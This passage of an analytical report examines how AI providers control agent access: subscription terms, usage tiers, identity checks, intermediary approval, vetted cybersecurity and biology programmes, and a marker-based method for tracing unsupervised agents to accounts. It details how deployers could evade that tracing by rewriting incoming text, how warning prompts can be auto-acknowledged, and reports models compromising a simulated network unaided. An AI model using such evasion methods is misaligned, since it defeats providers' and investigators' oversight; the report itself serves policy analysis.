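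The risk seemed much greater after 28 November, when a developer called Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his whole account, including his email. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) gives a timeline of what followed. Google said in its message that the account appeared to be one of several used to break its policies, possibly by a bot, and that it might delete the account from October 2027. Many developers assumed that Antigravity was the cause. One pointed out that if Claude, Grok or Codex banned him, he would lose a coding tool but keep his personal email.

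The next day Noah reported that Google had restored his account and that Antigravity had not caused the suspension. He had left the account unused for some time and then activated a gifted trial, which set off Google's automated fraud checks. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, confirmed this. On 30 November Google called the suspension a "false positive" unrelated to Gemini or Antigravity use, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also attributed it to automated security signals. Google promised wider use of text-message verification so that people could unlock such accounts themselves.

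Google also said that it normally responded to violations in Antigravity or Gemini by warning the user and then disabling only that service. Its earlier written terms were less clear. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that they allowed Google to suspend a user's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts". The terms of 1 December limit the suspension to Antigravity, offer an appeal and state that "this will have no impact on your broader Google account". The suspension that prompted the change was therefore not an example of the problem the new terms fixed, though the old wording had given developers some reason to worry.

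The new terms also let other software call Antigravity's harness, provided nobody has modified it. According to Copes, another coding agent can use it as a subagent, and a script can run it without a visible interface. Google still forbids three things:

- using Antigravity's login tokens in another program
- turning Antigravity into a raw model proxy, which takes requests from other software and passes them straight to the model
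- sharing accounts or pooling their allowances

A developer, shindgew, asked on Google's forum about building an editor integration, and a reply made a similar distinction. It said that the restriction on outside tools is aimed at people who harvest credentials, reverse-engineer unofficial APIs or run a proxy for many users, and that starting the official program on one's own computer complies with the terms.

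Another agent may be directing a model paid for by a flat-price subscription, either by calling the official harness or through a program that copies the login token. Google can follow the work more closely when the agent calls the harness, but neither method lets Google tell whether a person is supervising that agent.

| Provider | Other software calls the provider's own harness | Another company's harness uses the plan | What the provider forbids |
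|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Subscribers can use the Agent SDK and "claude -p"; platforms may host unmodified Claude Code | Blocked in April; later statements are unclear | Collecting login tokens, reselling access, routing customers' requests through their plans |
| OpenAI | Zed offers a connection to Codex | Participating tools only, with the user's permission | Sharing login details, reselling access |
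| Google | Yes, if the harness is unmodified | No | Using login tokens elsewhere, raw model proxies, pooling allowances |

### Safety, cost and competition

Cherny attributed the April block to cost and capacity, and Anthropic's other actions fit that explanation. An OpenClaw user who switched to an API key could keep the same model, tools and access to the computer. The AI Report mentions concerns about that access, prompt injection, and badly configured installations that anyone on the internet could reach. Paying more for the model doesn't solve any of these problems. Anthropic's paid plans also let subscribers schedule tasks in its own products, so the flat price covers some unattended work.

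Cost doesn't fully explain a ban on outside harnesses, because a plan's usage limits apply to any program. One possible reason is that the provider can't control how efficiently another harness works. In the example above, a run without caching cost almost seven times as much as one with it. Another is that outside agents make subscribers more likely to use their whole allowance. A provider could address either problem without a ban by counting outside use at a higher rate, much as Anthropic planned to do in June.

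It is harder to tell whether competition motivated Anthropic. It blocked OpenClaw less than two months after the software's creator joined OpenAI, but the timing doesn't prove that this was the reason. The effect on competition is clearer, because if a nightly run costs $158 through an outside harness and fits into a $20 plan through the provider's own, many people will choose the provider's harness even if it is worse. OpenAI also has commercial reasons for its more open policy, since it can attract developers and users whom Anthropic has turned away.

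Some of the rules do help with safety. A company that collects its customers' login tokens could lose them all in one theft, and a thief with a refresh token might keep using an account for a long time. Pooled accounts and programs disguised as Claude Code make it harder to tell which deployer started an agent. Bans on these practices help preserve the link between an agent and an accountable person, which an agent tier would need. Google's promise to leave the rest of the account alone may help too, because developers who fear losing their email have a reason to use a spare account that gives Google little information about them.

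Moving agents to the API has mixed effects. A deployer who pays for every request has more reason to notice an agent stuck in a loop. But a subscription normally stops such an agent at the plan's usage limit, unless the user has bought more usage, which Anthropic sells as usage credits. An agent on an API key can keep running all night if nobody has set a spending limit. Higher prices may also push some deployers to models the provider doesn't control. Axios found that some OpenClaw users responded to the April block by looking into models they could run on their own computers.

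## Usage tiers, identity checks and access through intermediaries

A deployer who moves an agent from a subscription to an API key needs a developer account. A new account starts with a low spending limit, which rises in stages with payments or use. Some models and functions also require proof of identity or separate approval, and customers in some countries can't get access at all. In their published requirements for these steps, OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention whether anyone will supervise the agent.

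### Spending and rate limits

A usage tier limits how much an organisation may spend in a month and how many requests and text tokens it may send in a minute. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, anyone in an allowed country can start on a free tier, and the account moves up automatically as its owner buys credits. According to its own *Rate limits*, Anthropic assigns tiers automatically based on usage history and account standing. It may start new organisations in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse.

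| Tier | How an organisation qualifies | Monthly limit | Requests per minute | Text tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Free | Allowed location | $100 | Varies by model | Varies by model |
| OpenAI Build | $5 in total credit purchases | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 in total credit purchases | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 in total credit purchases | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million |
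| Anthropic Start | Usage history and standing | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and standing | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output |
| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and standing | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4 million input, 800,000 output |
| Anthropic Custom | Arrangement with Anthropic | None | By arrangement | By arrangement |

The rates are for OpenAI's Astra models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic doesn't count repeated input it reads from its cache, so an agent that resends its history can process far more text than the table shows.

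OpenAI has made its top tier easier to reach. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Usage Tiers Drop to Three, and the Decisions API Opens* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI cut its paid tiers from five to three and lowered the top threshold from $1,000 to $500. The upper tiers reportedly used to require a wait of 7 to 30 days after the first payment, though Digital Matters couldn't confirm this on an OpenAI page. OpenAI's current guide mentions no wait, so a new customer can apparently reach the Grow tier on the first day.

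Anthropic has moved away from using payment to decide an account's usage tier. Under an older version of Anthropic's *Rate limits*, customers advanced through four tiers as their total credit purchases reached $5, $40, $200 and $400. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, no deposit or purchase now moves an account up. The one exception is that an organisation that links a Team plan to claim its API credits moves to at least the Build tier. Buying credits shows only that somebody paid, whereas placing accounts by their history gives Anthropic some record of their behaviour before it allows high volumes.

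Both companies also limit sudden growth in usage. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by at most 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a fleet of agents would need more than two hours to reach 40 million tokens a minute. Anthropic returns errors when usage rises too sharply and recommends starting scheduled jobs slowly. Both companies present these limits as a way to manage capacity, but the limits could also give a provider some warning of a swarm of agents.

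### What payment history reveals about an agent

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices per million text tokens of $10 for new input, $1 for repeated input and $50 for output, with a surcharge for storing text in the cache. At those prices, the overnight repair, with its 100 requests, would cost about $11. OpenAI's Build tier would allow about 46 such runs a month, and its Grow tier about 18,500, or some 600 a night. The monthly limit therefore restricts how many agents a new customer can run long before the per-minute limits do.

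But spending is a poor guide to what the agents do or how closely people supervise them. The agent that harasses people who try to cancel a service could write 1,000 messages of 200 text tokens each for $10 of Astra's output, well within the Build tier. A company with 200 programmers who approve every edit might need the Grow tier.

Payment makes some abuse harder. Someone running a large operation from many new accounts has to pay for each one, and a card payment may help investigators trace them. The monthly limit also stops runaway agents eventually. When an organisation reaches its tier's limit at Anthropic, it loses API access until the next month unless Anthropic raises the limit. A deployer on the Scale tier could lose $200,000 first, so setting its own lower limit is safer.

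OpenAI offers a spend alert, which sends a message but lets the agent continue, and a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. A developer who leaves an agent running unattended needs the hard limit. Anthropic lets customers divide an organisation into workspaces with separate limits, but warns that a spend limit on the default workspace may not stop Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service. The organisation's overall limit does apply to these agents.

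### Proof of identity

Spending more doesn't necessarily give a customer access to every model. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that OpenAI may require identity verification, business verification or both before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes.

For an identity check, a person needs an original, physical identity document, such as a passport, driving licence or residence permit, from a country OpenAI supports. OpenAI may also ask for a selfie. A business check can involve the organisation's legal name, address, registration or tax number and official documents. OpenAI may also ask about the organisation's activities or intended use, so it can learn something about purpose that it couldn't learn from payment history. But a company could describe its purpose accurately and still leave its agents unattended.

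OpenAI's help article doesn't list the models that require verification. Business Standard (2025) reported that the scheme, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025, was meant to reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to developers. Payment didn't exempt users from verification. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer in the highest usage tier posted an error message refusing access to an image model until the organisation was verified.

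The identity check could also apply to one function of a model rather than the whole model. In *O3 model fails to work and requires verification*, a thread on the forum of the automation company n8n, a user reported that OpenAI's o3 failed in n8n but ran elsewhere with the same API key. The cause seemed to be streaming, in which the API returns text as the model produces it. These reports come from individual users and concern older models.

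Passing an identity check may not be enough to get access to a model. OpenAI limited early access to approved organisations, according to *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. People who had verified their identity for OpenAI's cybersecurity programme did not automatically get access to the preview.

Anthropic asks for similar documents. According to its article *Identity verification on Claude*, customers may have to verify their identity when they use certain capabilities or during routine account checks. An individual needs a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic uses the results to confirm who the customer is, and the article doesn't mention asking what the customer intends to do.

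Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view the records, for example during an appeal, but doesn't copy the images to its own systems. Anthropic also decides how long Persona keeps them, but its help article doesn't specify the period. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the system also turns the selfie into a template of the person's facial geometry, which makes the check more intrusive. OpenAI's article doesn't specify what the company keeps.

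Neither company's help article gives figures on whether abuse fell after the checks began, but there is good reason to expect some effect. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, whereas the 2025 rule allowed a new one every 90 days, so someone who loses a verified account needs another person's documents to replace it. This should deter people who have a reputation or a business to lose, but it should do less against criminals who can get other people's documents. The checks probably do nothing to prevent accidents, though they are useful for finding the deployer afterwards.

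OpenAI could measure how well the identity check deters misuse by introducing it for randomly chosen groups of accounts at different times. The most useful measure to compare between groups would be how often people return after OpenAI bans them. Counting violations alone would be misleading, because customers who refuse to verify may take their misuse to another provider.

### Refusal by region or ownership

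Providers may also turn away customers who pay and prove who they are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes Anthropic's regional rule, whose current wording took effect on 12 November. Nobody may use Claude in a region Anthropic doesn't support. The ban also covers organisations headquartered or incorporated there, and organisations elsewhere if people or companies in such a region control them or own a majority stake. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification.

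Suppose a company in Singapore runs a translation agent and is 60% owned by a parent company in an unsupported region. The company would be ineligible even if an employee in Singapore paid with a local card and showed a genuine Singaporean passport. Anthropic would need to know who owns the company, and it could learn this from a registration number only if the official register lists owners. Control is even harder to establish, because a shareholder with 40% of the votes may control a company through a private agreement.

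Regional rules address who benefits from a model, and they treat a closely supervised agent in an unsupported region more strictly than an unsupervised one in a supported region. They are much less effective if an excluded company can buy access to the same model from an intermediary that doesn't check who owns its customers.

### Restrictions on computer use

Computer use, in which a model looks at screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes, lets an agent work through almost any website or program that a person can use, including those without an API. It once had its own access requirements. In *New tools for building agents* (2025), OpenAI offered it as a preview to "select developers" in the top three of its five usage tiers.

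OpenAI had safety reasons to be cautious. The model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of work on ordinary computers, compared with 72.4% for people. OpenAI warned that the model could make inadvertent mistakes and recommended human oversight, especially outside the browser. It also added confirmation prompts for sensitive tasks and checks for prompt injection. But payment was a poor way to select customers who could handle those risks, and it didn't guarantee access. In *What are criterias to access the `computer-use-preview` besides tier 3 api?*, a customer reported reaching the third tier mainly to use the model and still being unable to get it.

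Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* said that customers had to register to apply for access, which Microsoft would grant according to its own criteria. Customers already approved for another restricted model still had to apply.

Microsoft also published instructions for a person to review the agent's actions whenever the API raised a warning, and to watch actively on sensitive sites. The API raised a warning if a screenshot seemed to contain malicious instructions or if the agent had reached an irrelevant or sensitive website, and the agent could not continue until the developer's program acknowledged it. Microsoft's sample program displays "Do you want to proceed?" and waits for an answer. As with Anthropic's callbacks, a developer could instead write a program that acknowledges the warning without asking anyone.

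OpenAI now lists computer use among the tools of GPT-6 Astra, a general model with published rate limits from the Build tier upwards. Its page on the model no longer mentions selected developers or a minimum tier for computer use, though OpenAI warns that a rate limit doesn't prove that a particular account has access. Microsoft still restricted access on its platform, but the restriction applied to the whole model. futurework.blog's *GPT-6 Astra in Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported in September that Microsoft was offering Astra through a Limited Access Program. Microsoft advertised it for updating customer records and processing forms, but also for writing documents and presentations, so restricting the model would also affect people who only want help with a report.

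Restricting the computer-use tool would target agents more precisely. But Astra accepts images and can call developer-defined tools, so a developer could build a similar function without the official tool. Once a general model can interpret a screen, a provider that wants to control computer use has to watch for it in ordinary requests or vet everyone who uses the model.

### Prior approval for intermediaries

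A provider's admission checks apply to the account that pays for the requests. If that account belongs to an intermediary, the people using the model may never have gone through those checks. OpenAI's approval rule of 20 November addresses this problem.

OpenAI's Usage Policies require anyone who runs a service that lets third parties "directly access" OpenAI's models to get prior review and approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) lists model routers and AI gateways as OpenAI's examples of such services. A router sends each customer's requests to one of several models. Once approved, an intermediary must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with concerns and enforce the rules consistently across its services.

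The shop with a customer service agent is exempt because it only uses the model for its own features, while a router that lets the shop choose among 200 models is not. Other services are harder to classify. A company might offer an "assistant" that passes on whatever users type with hardly any instructions of its own, giving them something close to direct access. Another company might host agents that run day and night for thousands of small businesses, and it would probably be exempt if it built the model into its own product, however little anyone supervised the agents.

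OpenAI's stated reason is to keep safeguards consistent wherever people reach its models. This makes sense, because someone OpenAI has banned could otherwise return through a router that doesn't share information about abuse. Reviewing intermediaries should also be more manageable than reviewing every application, which OpenAI stopped doing in 2022, because there are far fewer intermediaries and each can be responsible for many customers.

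The rule also has commercial value to OpenAI. Routers make it easy to compare prices and switch to a competitor, and they now need OpenAI's permission to keep offering its models. The Usage Policies give no criteria for approval and no deadline for a decision. A router that OpenAI rejected would lose business even if its safeguards were good. OpenAI may have both safety and commercial reasons for the rule, and its decisions will be better evidence of their relative weight than the policy's wording. The safety explanation will look stronger if OpenAI approves routers that compete with its own services and refuses those that ignore abuse.

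### Training rival models on outputs

Providers also want to know their customers because a model's answers can help train a competing model. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to extract its models or use their output to develop competing ones. The Usage Policies that took effect on 20 November specify that customers may not use OpenAI's models to write training data or tasks, score or rank answers, or choose training examples for models intended as substitutes for OpenAI's. The ban applies even if somebody else trains the substitute.

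OpenAI's rule against using outputs to train rival models could affect people who aren't building a model. It covers outputs from ordinary use that someone later supplies for training. For example, a shop that uses an agent to answer customers may not sell the transcripts to a company training a rival to ChatGPT. Customers may still use OpenAI's models for research, software development and evaluation within these limits.

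OpenAI explains that training on its outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without the safeguards. This is a real safety concern, but the rule protects OpenAI's business just as directly. Unless OpenAI agrees to an exception, the rule prohibits using its outputs to train a substitute, even one with better safeguards than OpenAI's. A rule aimed only at safety would presumably allow that.

Usage tiers slow this kind of copying. An account on Build that spent its entire $500 on Astra's output would get 10 million text tokens, and one on Grow could get 4 billion. Someone could divide the work among many accounts, but this is harder when each one needs a different identity document. Requests sent through an intermediary may be hidden among those of thousands of innocent customers. The approval rule and the training rule therefore support each other, whichever motive is more important.

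### How a complaint gets lost between companies

Suppose a traveller asks an app's agent to find a hotel that will accept her dog. The agent misreads the replies and keeps writing to the same 30 hotels all night. The app sends its model requests to a router, which forwards them to the model's provider.

| Party | What it has | Whom it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | The messages and the times they arrived | The sender's address, which may be new or shared |
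| App | The traveller's account and the agent's work | The traveller |
| Router | Requests charged to the app | The app |
| Provider | Requests charged to the router | The router |

The hotel doesn't know which of these companies to contact. If it did reach the provider, the provider would find the router's account, and suspending that account would cut off everyone who used the router. The router could find the app if it had kept enough information to match the request, and the app could then find the traveller. A missing record at any point ends the search. OpenRouter doesn't log prompts by default, which protects its customers' privacy but would leave OpenRouter with less information to search.

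Each company can also reasonably expect another to act. OpenAI advises developers to limit how much each of their users can do, and to consider a manual review of anyone who exceeds the limit. It also suggests reserving bulk processing and automated social media posting for trusted customers. This advice is sensible for the app, the only company in the example that deals with the traveller. But OpenAI only suggests it, and a router may not know whether the app has followed it.

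The companies could keep each request linked to a customer by attaching codes to it. The app would add one code for the traveller, and the router would add another for the app. The provider wouldn't learn anyone's name, but it could ask the router to stop one customer's agent without blocking the rest. This works only if each company keeps its codes stable and answers questions about them promptly, including at night.

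### Tracing an agent back to an account

The hotel still has to find the right provider in the first place. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to do this by planting a marker in something the agent will read:

1. An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the marker in a hotel's reply and records when the agent reads it.
2. The investigator sends the marker and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
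3. Each provider searches the requests it logged during that window and ranks the sessions that match.
4. The provider can warn the deployer or suspend the account, or it can give the investigator information for a legal case.

The method works because the agent has to send what it reads to the model. The provider runs the search, so the investigator doesn't see other customers' conversations. Deployers don't have to register their agents in advance.

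If the deployer isn't trying to hide, the marker can be an unusual string such as a booking reference. In the tests, the search found every such string that reached the model. Some never reached it, because agents often strip or summarise web pages first. When another language model had extracted the text, the visible markers for which Chocron and colleagues show results still got through more than 60% of the time.

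A deployer trying to avoid detection can destroy an exact string by rewriting incoming text. To counter this, the investigator hides the signal in the meaning or style of the content, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic. The investigator secretly chooses k properties from a longer list, and the provider reports a match if a session contains at least m of them. In the conversation tests the list had 30 properties, which allows 142,506 different sets of five, so a deployer who knew the whole list still wouldn't know which set to look for. The properties are meant to matter for the task, so removing them should make the agent worse at it.

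| Setting, with five properties | Marked sessions found | After general rewording | After rewriting by someone who knows the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, at least 4 present | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations, at least 3 present | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises, at least 4 present | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An informed deployer could therefore defeat most searches of short conversations at this setting. When each conversation had nine properties, the same kind of rewriting reduced detection only from 100% to 84.7%. It also removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in the messages, which would seriously hamper an agent trying to book a room. A deployer could instead discard every conversation that looked suspicious, but in one test this also discarded 84% of the ordinary ones.

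The last column matters more than it may appear to, because a provider searches many innocent sessions for one guilty one. The expected number of false matches is:

false matches = number of unmarked sessions × false-match rate

If 10,000 unrelated conversations fell within the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter rule that required six of nine properties reduced the rate to 0.20%, or about 20 conversations, but found only 79% of the marked ones. Repeating the search with a fresh set of properties would shorten the list further, but by less than multiplying the two rates suggests, because a conversation that naturally contains many of the properties is likely to match again. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a list of candidates that staff should review before anyone takes action.

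The tests were also easier than real use in some ways. Another language model generated the conversations, and the hacking tests had only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Chocron and colleagues didn't try the method on a provider's live traffic.

Much depends on whether the investigator can reach the agent. An agent that keeps writing to a hotel is easy to answer. An agent that breaks into one company and moves on is harder to reach, because the investigator must predict where it will go next and place the marker there. If the agent has finished its work, a new marker is useless, but the investigator might still search the provider's logs for unusual text that the agent read earlier, such as an order number. This works only if the victim kept a copy of the text and the provider still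 has the logs, which may not exist for a customer with zero data retention.

The method covers only models that another company hosts, including open-weight models on services such as OpenRouter, since those services have accounts too. It doesn't cover open-weight models that people run entirely on their own machines. If the request came through a router, the frontier provider's search leads to the company that runs the router, which then has to do its own search.

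A successful search identifies an account, but the provider must still connect it to a person or company. Identity checks help with this even if they deter nobody. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes making the connection in advance through identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legal identity. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also supports giving agents a traceable identity. With such a link, the hotel could ask the company that issued the identity to contact the deployer the same night.

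Identity binding depends on the deployer's cooperation, while a marker search is designed to work without it. A provider could offer binding to honest deployers as part of an agent tier and reserve marker searches for agents that arrive without an identity or with a doubtful one. Either method can lead to the wrong person if someone opened the account with borrowed documents. In that case, the provider may have good grounds to stop the agent immediately, but it needs more evidence before it blames the person named on the account.

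## Access programmes for high-risk capabilities

Checking a user's identity doesn't tell a provider whether to help that person look for security flaws, because a hospital's security engineer and a thief may want the same analysis of the same software. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run verification programmes that give vetted applicants a model with some safeguards adjusted for legitimate work. Google has instead given security specialists access to a model shortly before its general release. These are the working schemes closest to a stricter access tier, although none began as a way to control unsupervised agents.

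The first access programmes were small. In May 2025 Anthropic vetted users by hand before exempting them from its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous answers. It checked whether their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. By April 2026 only about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI saw similar risks but chose to admit more cyber defenders, with stricter verification for more powerful tools.

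### One model under two names

In November 2026 Anthropic released a single underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, as it had done with version 5.1. Anyone with a paid plan or an API account can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards and is for customers Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes these customers as organisations, but the company's cybersecurity programme also gives some individuals access. Both products cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

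When Fable's safeguards flag a request, an older model usually answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that most Claude apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. If a suspicious file triggers the safeguards halfway through an agent's overnight run, a weaker model could therefore end up doing part of the work.

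Fable and Mythos differ only slightly in performance outside the sensitive fields. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards now intervene less often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported an 85% cut in biology fallbacks for an earlier version.

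Anthropic also advertises Fable as able to run engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. It sells this ability to ordinary subscribers, so it evidently considers knowledge of cybersecurity and biology more dangerous than long unsupervised runs in themselves.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for people whose legitimate work the safeguards keep blocking. Customers don't need any of the tiers to review their own code or fix known flaws.

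| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
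| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Every applicant goes through an identity check, describes their security work and accepts the terms. For Red Team Access, a company's in-house team must also prove that the company has a security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team must show its skill through professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. An outside testing firm can qualify with a single recognised accreditation. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. It had earlier restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations only after the government approved.

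Approval adjusts the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not the biology safeguards. Anthropic still forbids some acts in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. It keeps customers' data by default to check for misuse, but organisations that are already exempt from this can remain exempt.

Approved customers must also protect their accounts. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication and new API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will no longer allow long-lived keys. In the two higher tiers, staff must pass background checks and work on devices the organisation controls, and the network must restrict outgoing connections. These conditions make sense because anyone who stole an approved account would get the looser safeguards without being vetted.

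By default, customers may use the programme only on their own organisation's systems. A firm that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval, and must give Anthropic a security contact and the name of a company officer who signs off. If the firm offers a managed service, its staff must review the finished work before the client receives it, and the client may never give the model instructions. Firms that serve clients without approval can lose their access. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds the user limit in the developer console automatically loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

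Rejected applicants may try again after seven days. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal, such as work that isn't mainly defensive, an identity Anthropic can't confirm, or a risk that a government could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Neither version reports how many organisations have applied or how many Anthropic has accepted or refused. The closest figures come from Project Glasswing, an earlier programme for Mythos models, which Anthropic extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

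Life scientists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. The consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) reported that in September 2026 the programme was open by invitation only and reduced biology safeguards for vetted researchers. Anthropic now accepts applications from researchers. A laboratory that studies viruses and also tests its own network's security would need approval from both programmes, since its scientific record and biosafety training do not show that it can test a network safely.

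### OpenAI's Daybreak and biology programmes

OpenAI launched its cybersecurity access programme in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justified the programme partly by the arrival of models that can work on their own for hours or even days. According to the news site TestingCatalog, OpenAI was expanding the programme in April to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

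The scheme is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak and has two tiers. Adults and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers work like analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply. OpenAI judges applications on the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

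The effect of approval depends on the model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but reducing them on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, requires Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber is available only to Daybreak Red organisations that pass a further review and set up extra security, including a list of the internet addresses they may connect from. A company already in the programme therefore doesn't automatically get looser safeguards on each new model.

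After OpenAI approves a customer for Daybreak, the ordinary safeguards stay on until an administrator gives particular employees or projects access and someone then switches Daybreak on for the request. In the API, the developer's code does this with a field that names the programme. Customers may use Daybreak only for internal work, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell it or build it into a product. They must accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, but the company's description of Daybreak lists no separate grounds for removal and doesn't give waiting times or the numbers of people admitted or refused.

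For biology, OpenAI used to offer special access to selected institutions that already had service agreements with it. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes reviews of these institutions' biosafety and security controls. The current scheme accepts applications from organisations with a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits their mission. Approved uses can include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching. OpenAI directs organisations that need its most capable biology models to a separate route, GPT-Rosalind.

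Under the contract terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer may use the programme only for the work in its approved application and must tell OpenAI if any of its answers change. In the security attestations, the customer confirms that it has channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees access to the programme. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, and a customer that breaks the terms may have to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over the resulting harm.

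This contract already contains several parts of the example tier for agents, including an accountable person, a declared purpose and incident reports. Its reporting deadline is shorter than the example's 72 hours. OpenAI can demand this much because its customers are institutions, most of which already have compliance staff. A developer who works alone would have to monitor themselves for insider threats.

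### Google's early release to defenders

Google has staged access over time instead of using permanent vetting. Gemini 4 Carbon, announced on 28 October 2026, is designed for long agentic programming work and for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Google gave it first to a small group of cyber defenders. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google planned to add trusted partners through its Fairwind Program and was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release.

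On 10 November Google made Gemini 4 Carbon available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the US, could then use the model in Antigravity, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026).

The defenders' head start lasted 13 days at most. That could be long enough to find and fix flaws in a few important programs, but probably not for every hospital and small business to install the fixes. The early release also didn't settle who should use a powerful security agent in the long run.

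Even a permanent access programme limits who can use a capability only until open-weight models match it. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on its cybersecurity tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, people will eventually be able to download a capability that Anthropic or OpenAI now gives only to approved applicants.

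| Scheme | Who may join | What they get | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Organisations, and individuals in the lowest tier | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with adjusted cybersecurity safeguards | Data retention by default, account security, separate approval for client work |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Adjusted biology safeguards | 30-day data retention by default for Mythos models |
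| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue and Red | Organisations, and individuals in Blue | Fewer refusals on certain models; Red also opens specialised models | Internal, authorised work only; off until switched on |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations with a suitable research purpose | Main models for approved biology work | Named overseer, reports within 24 hours, use limited to the application |
| Google, early release of Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cyber defenders, with trusted partners to follow | The model before its general release | Restriction ended on 10 November |

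### The Zero Energy test

Security agents became a more urgent concern in December, when the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. The institute's earlier network was small and weakly defended. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. The institute asked models to compromise it without human help.

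GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. The AI Security Institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

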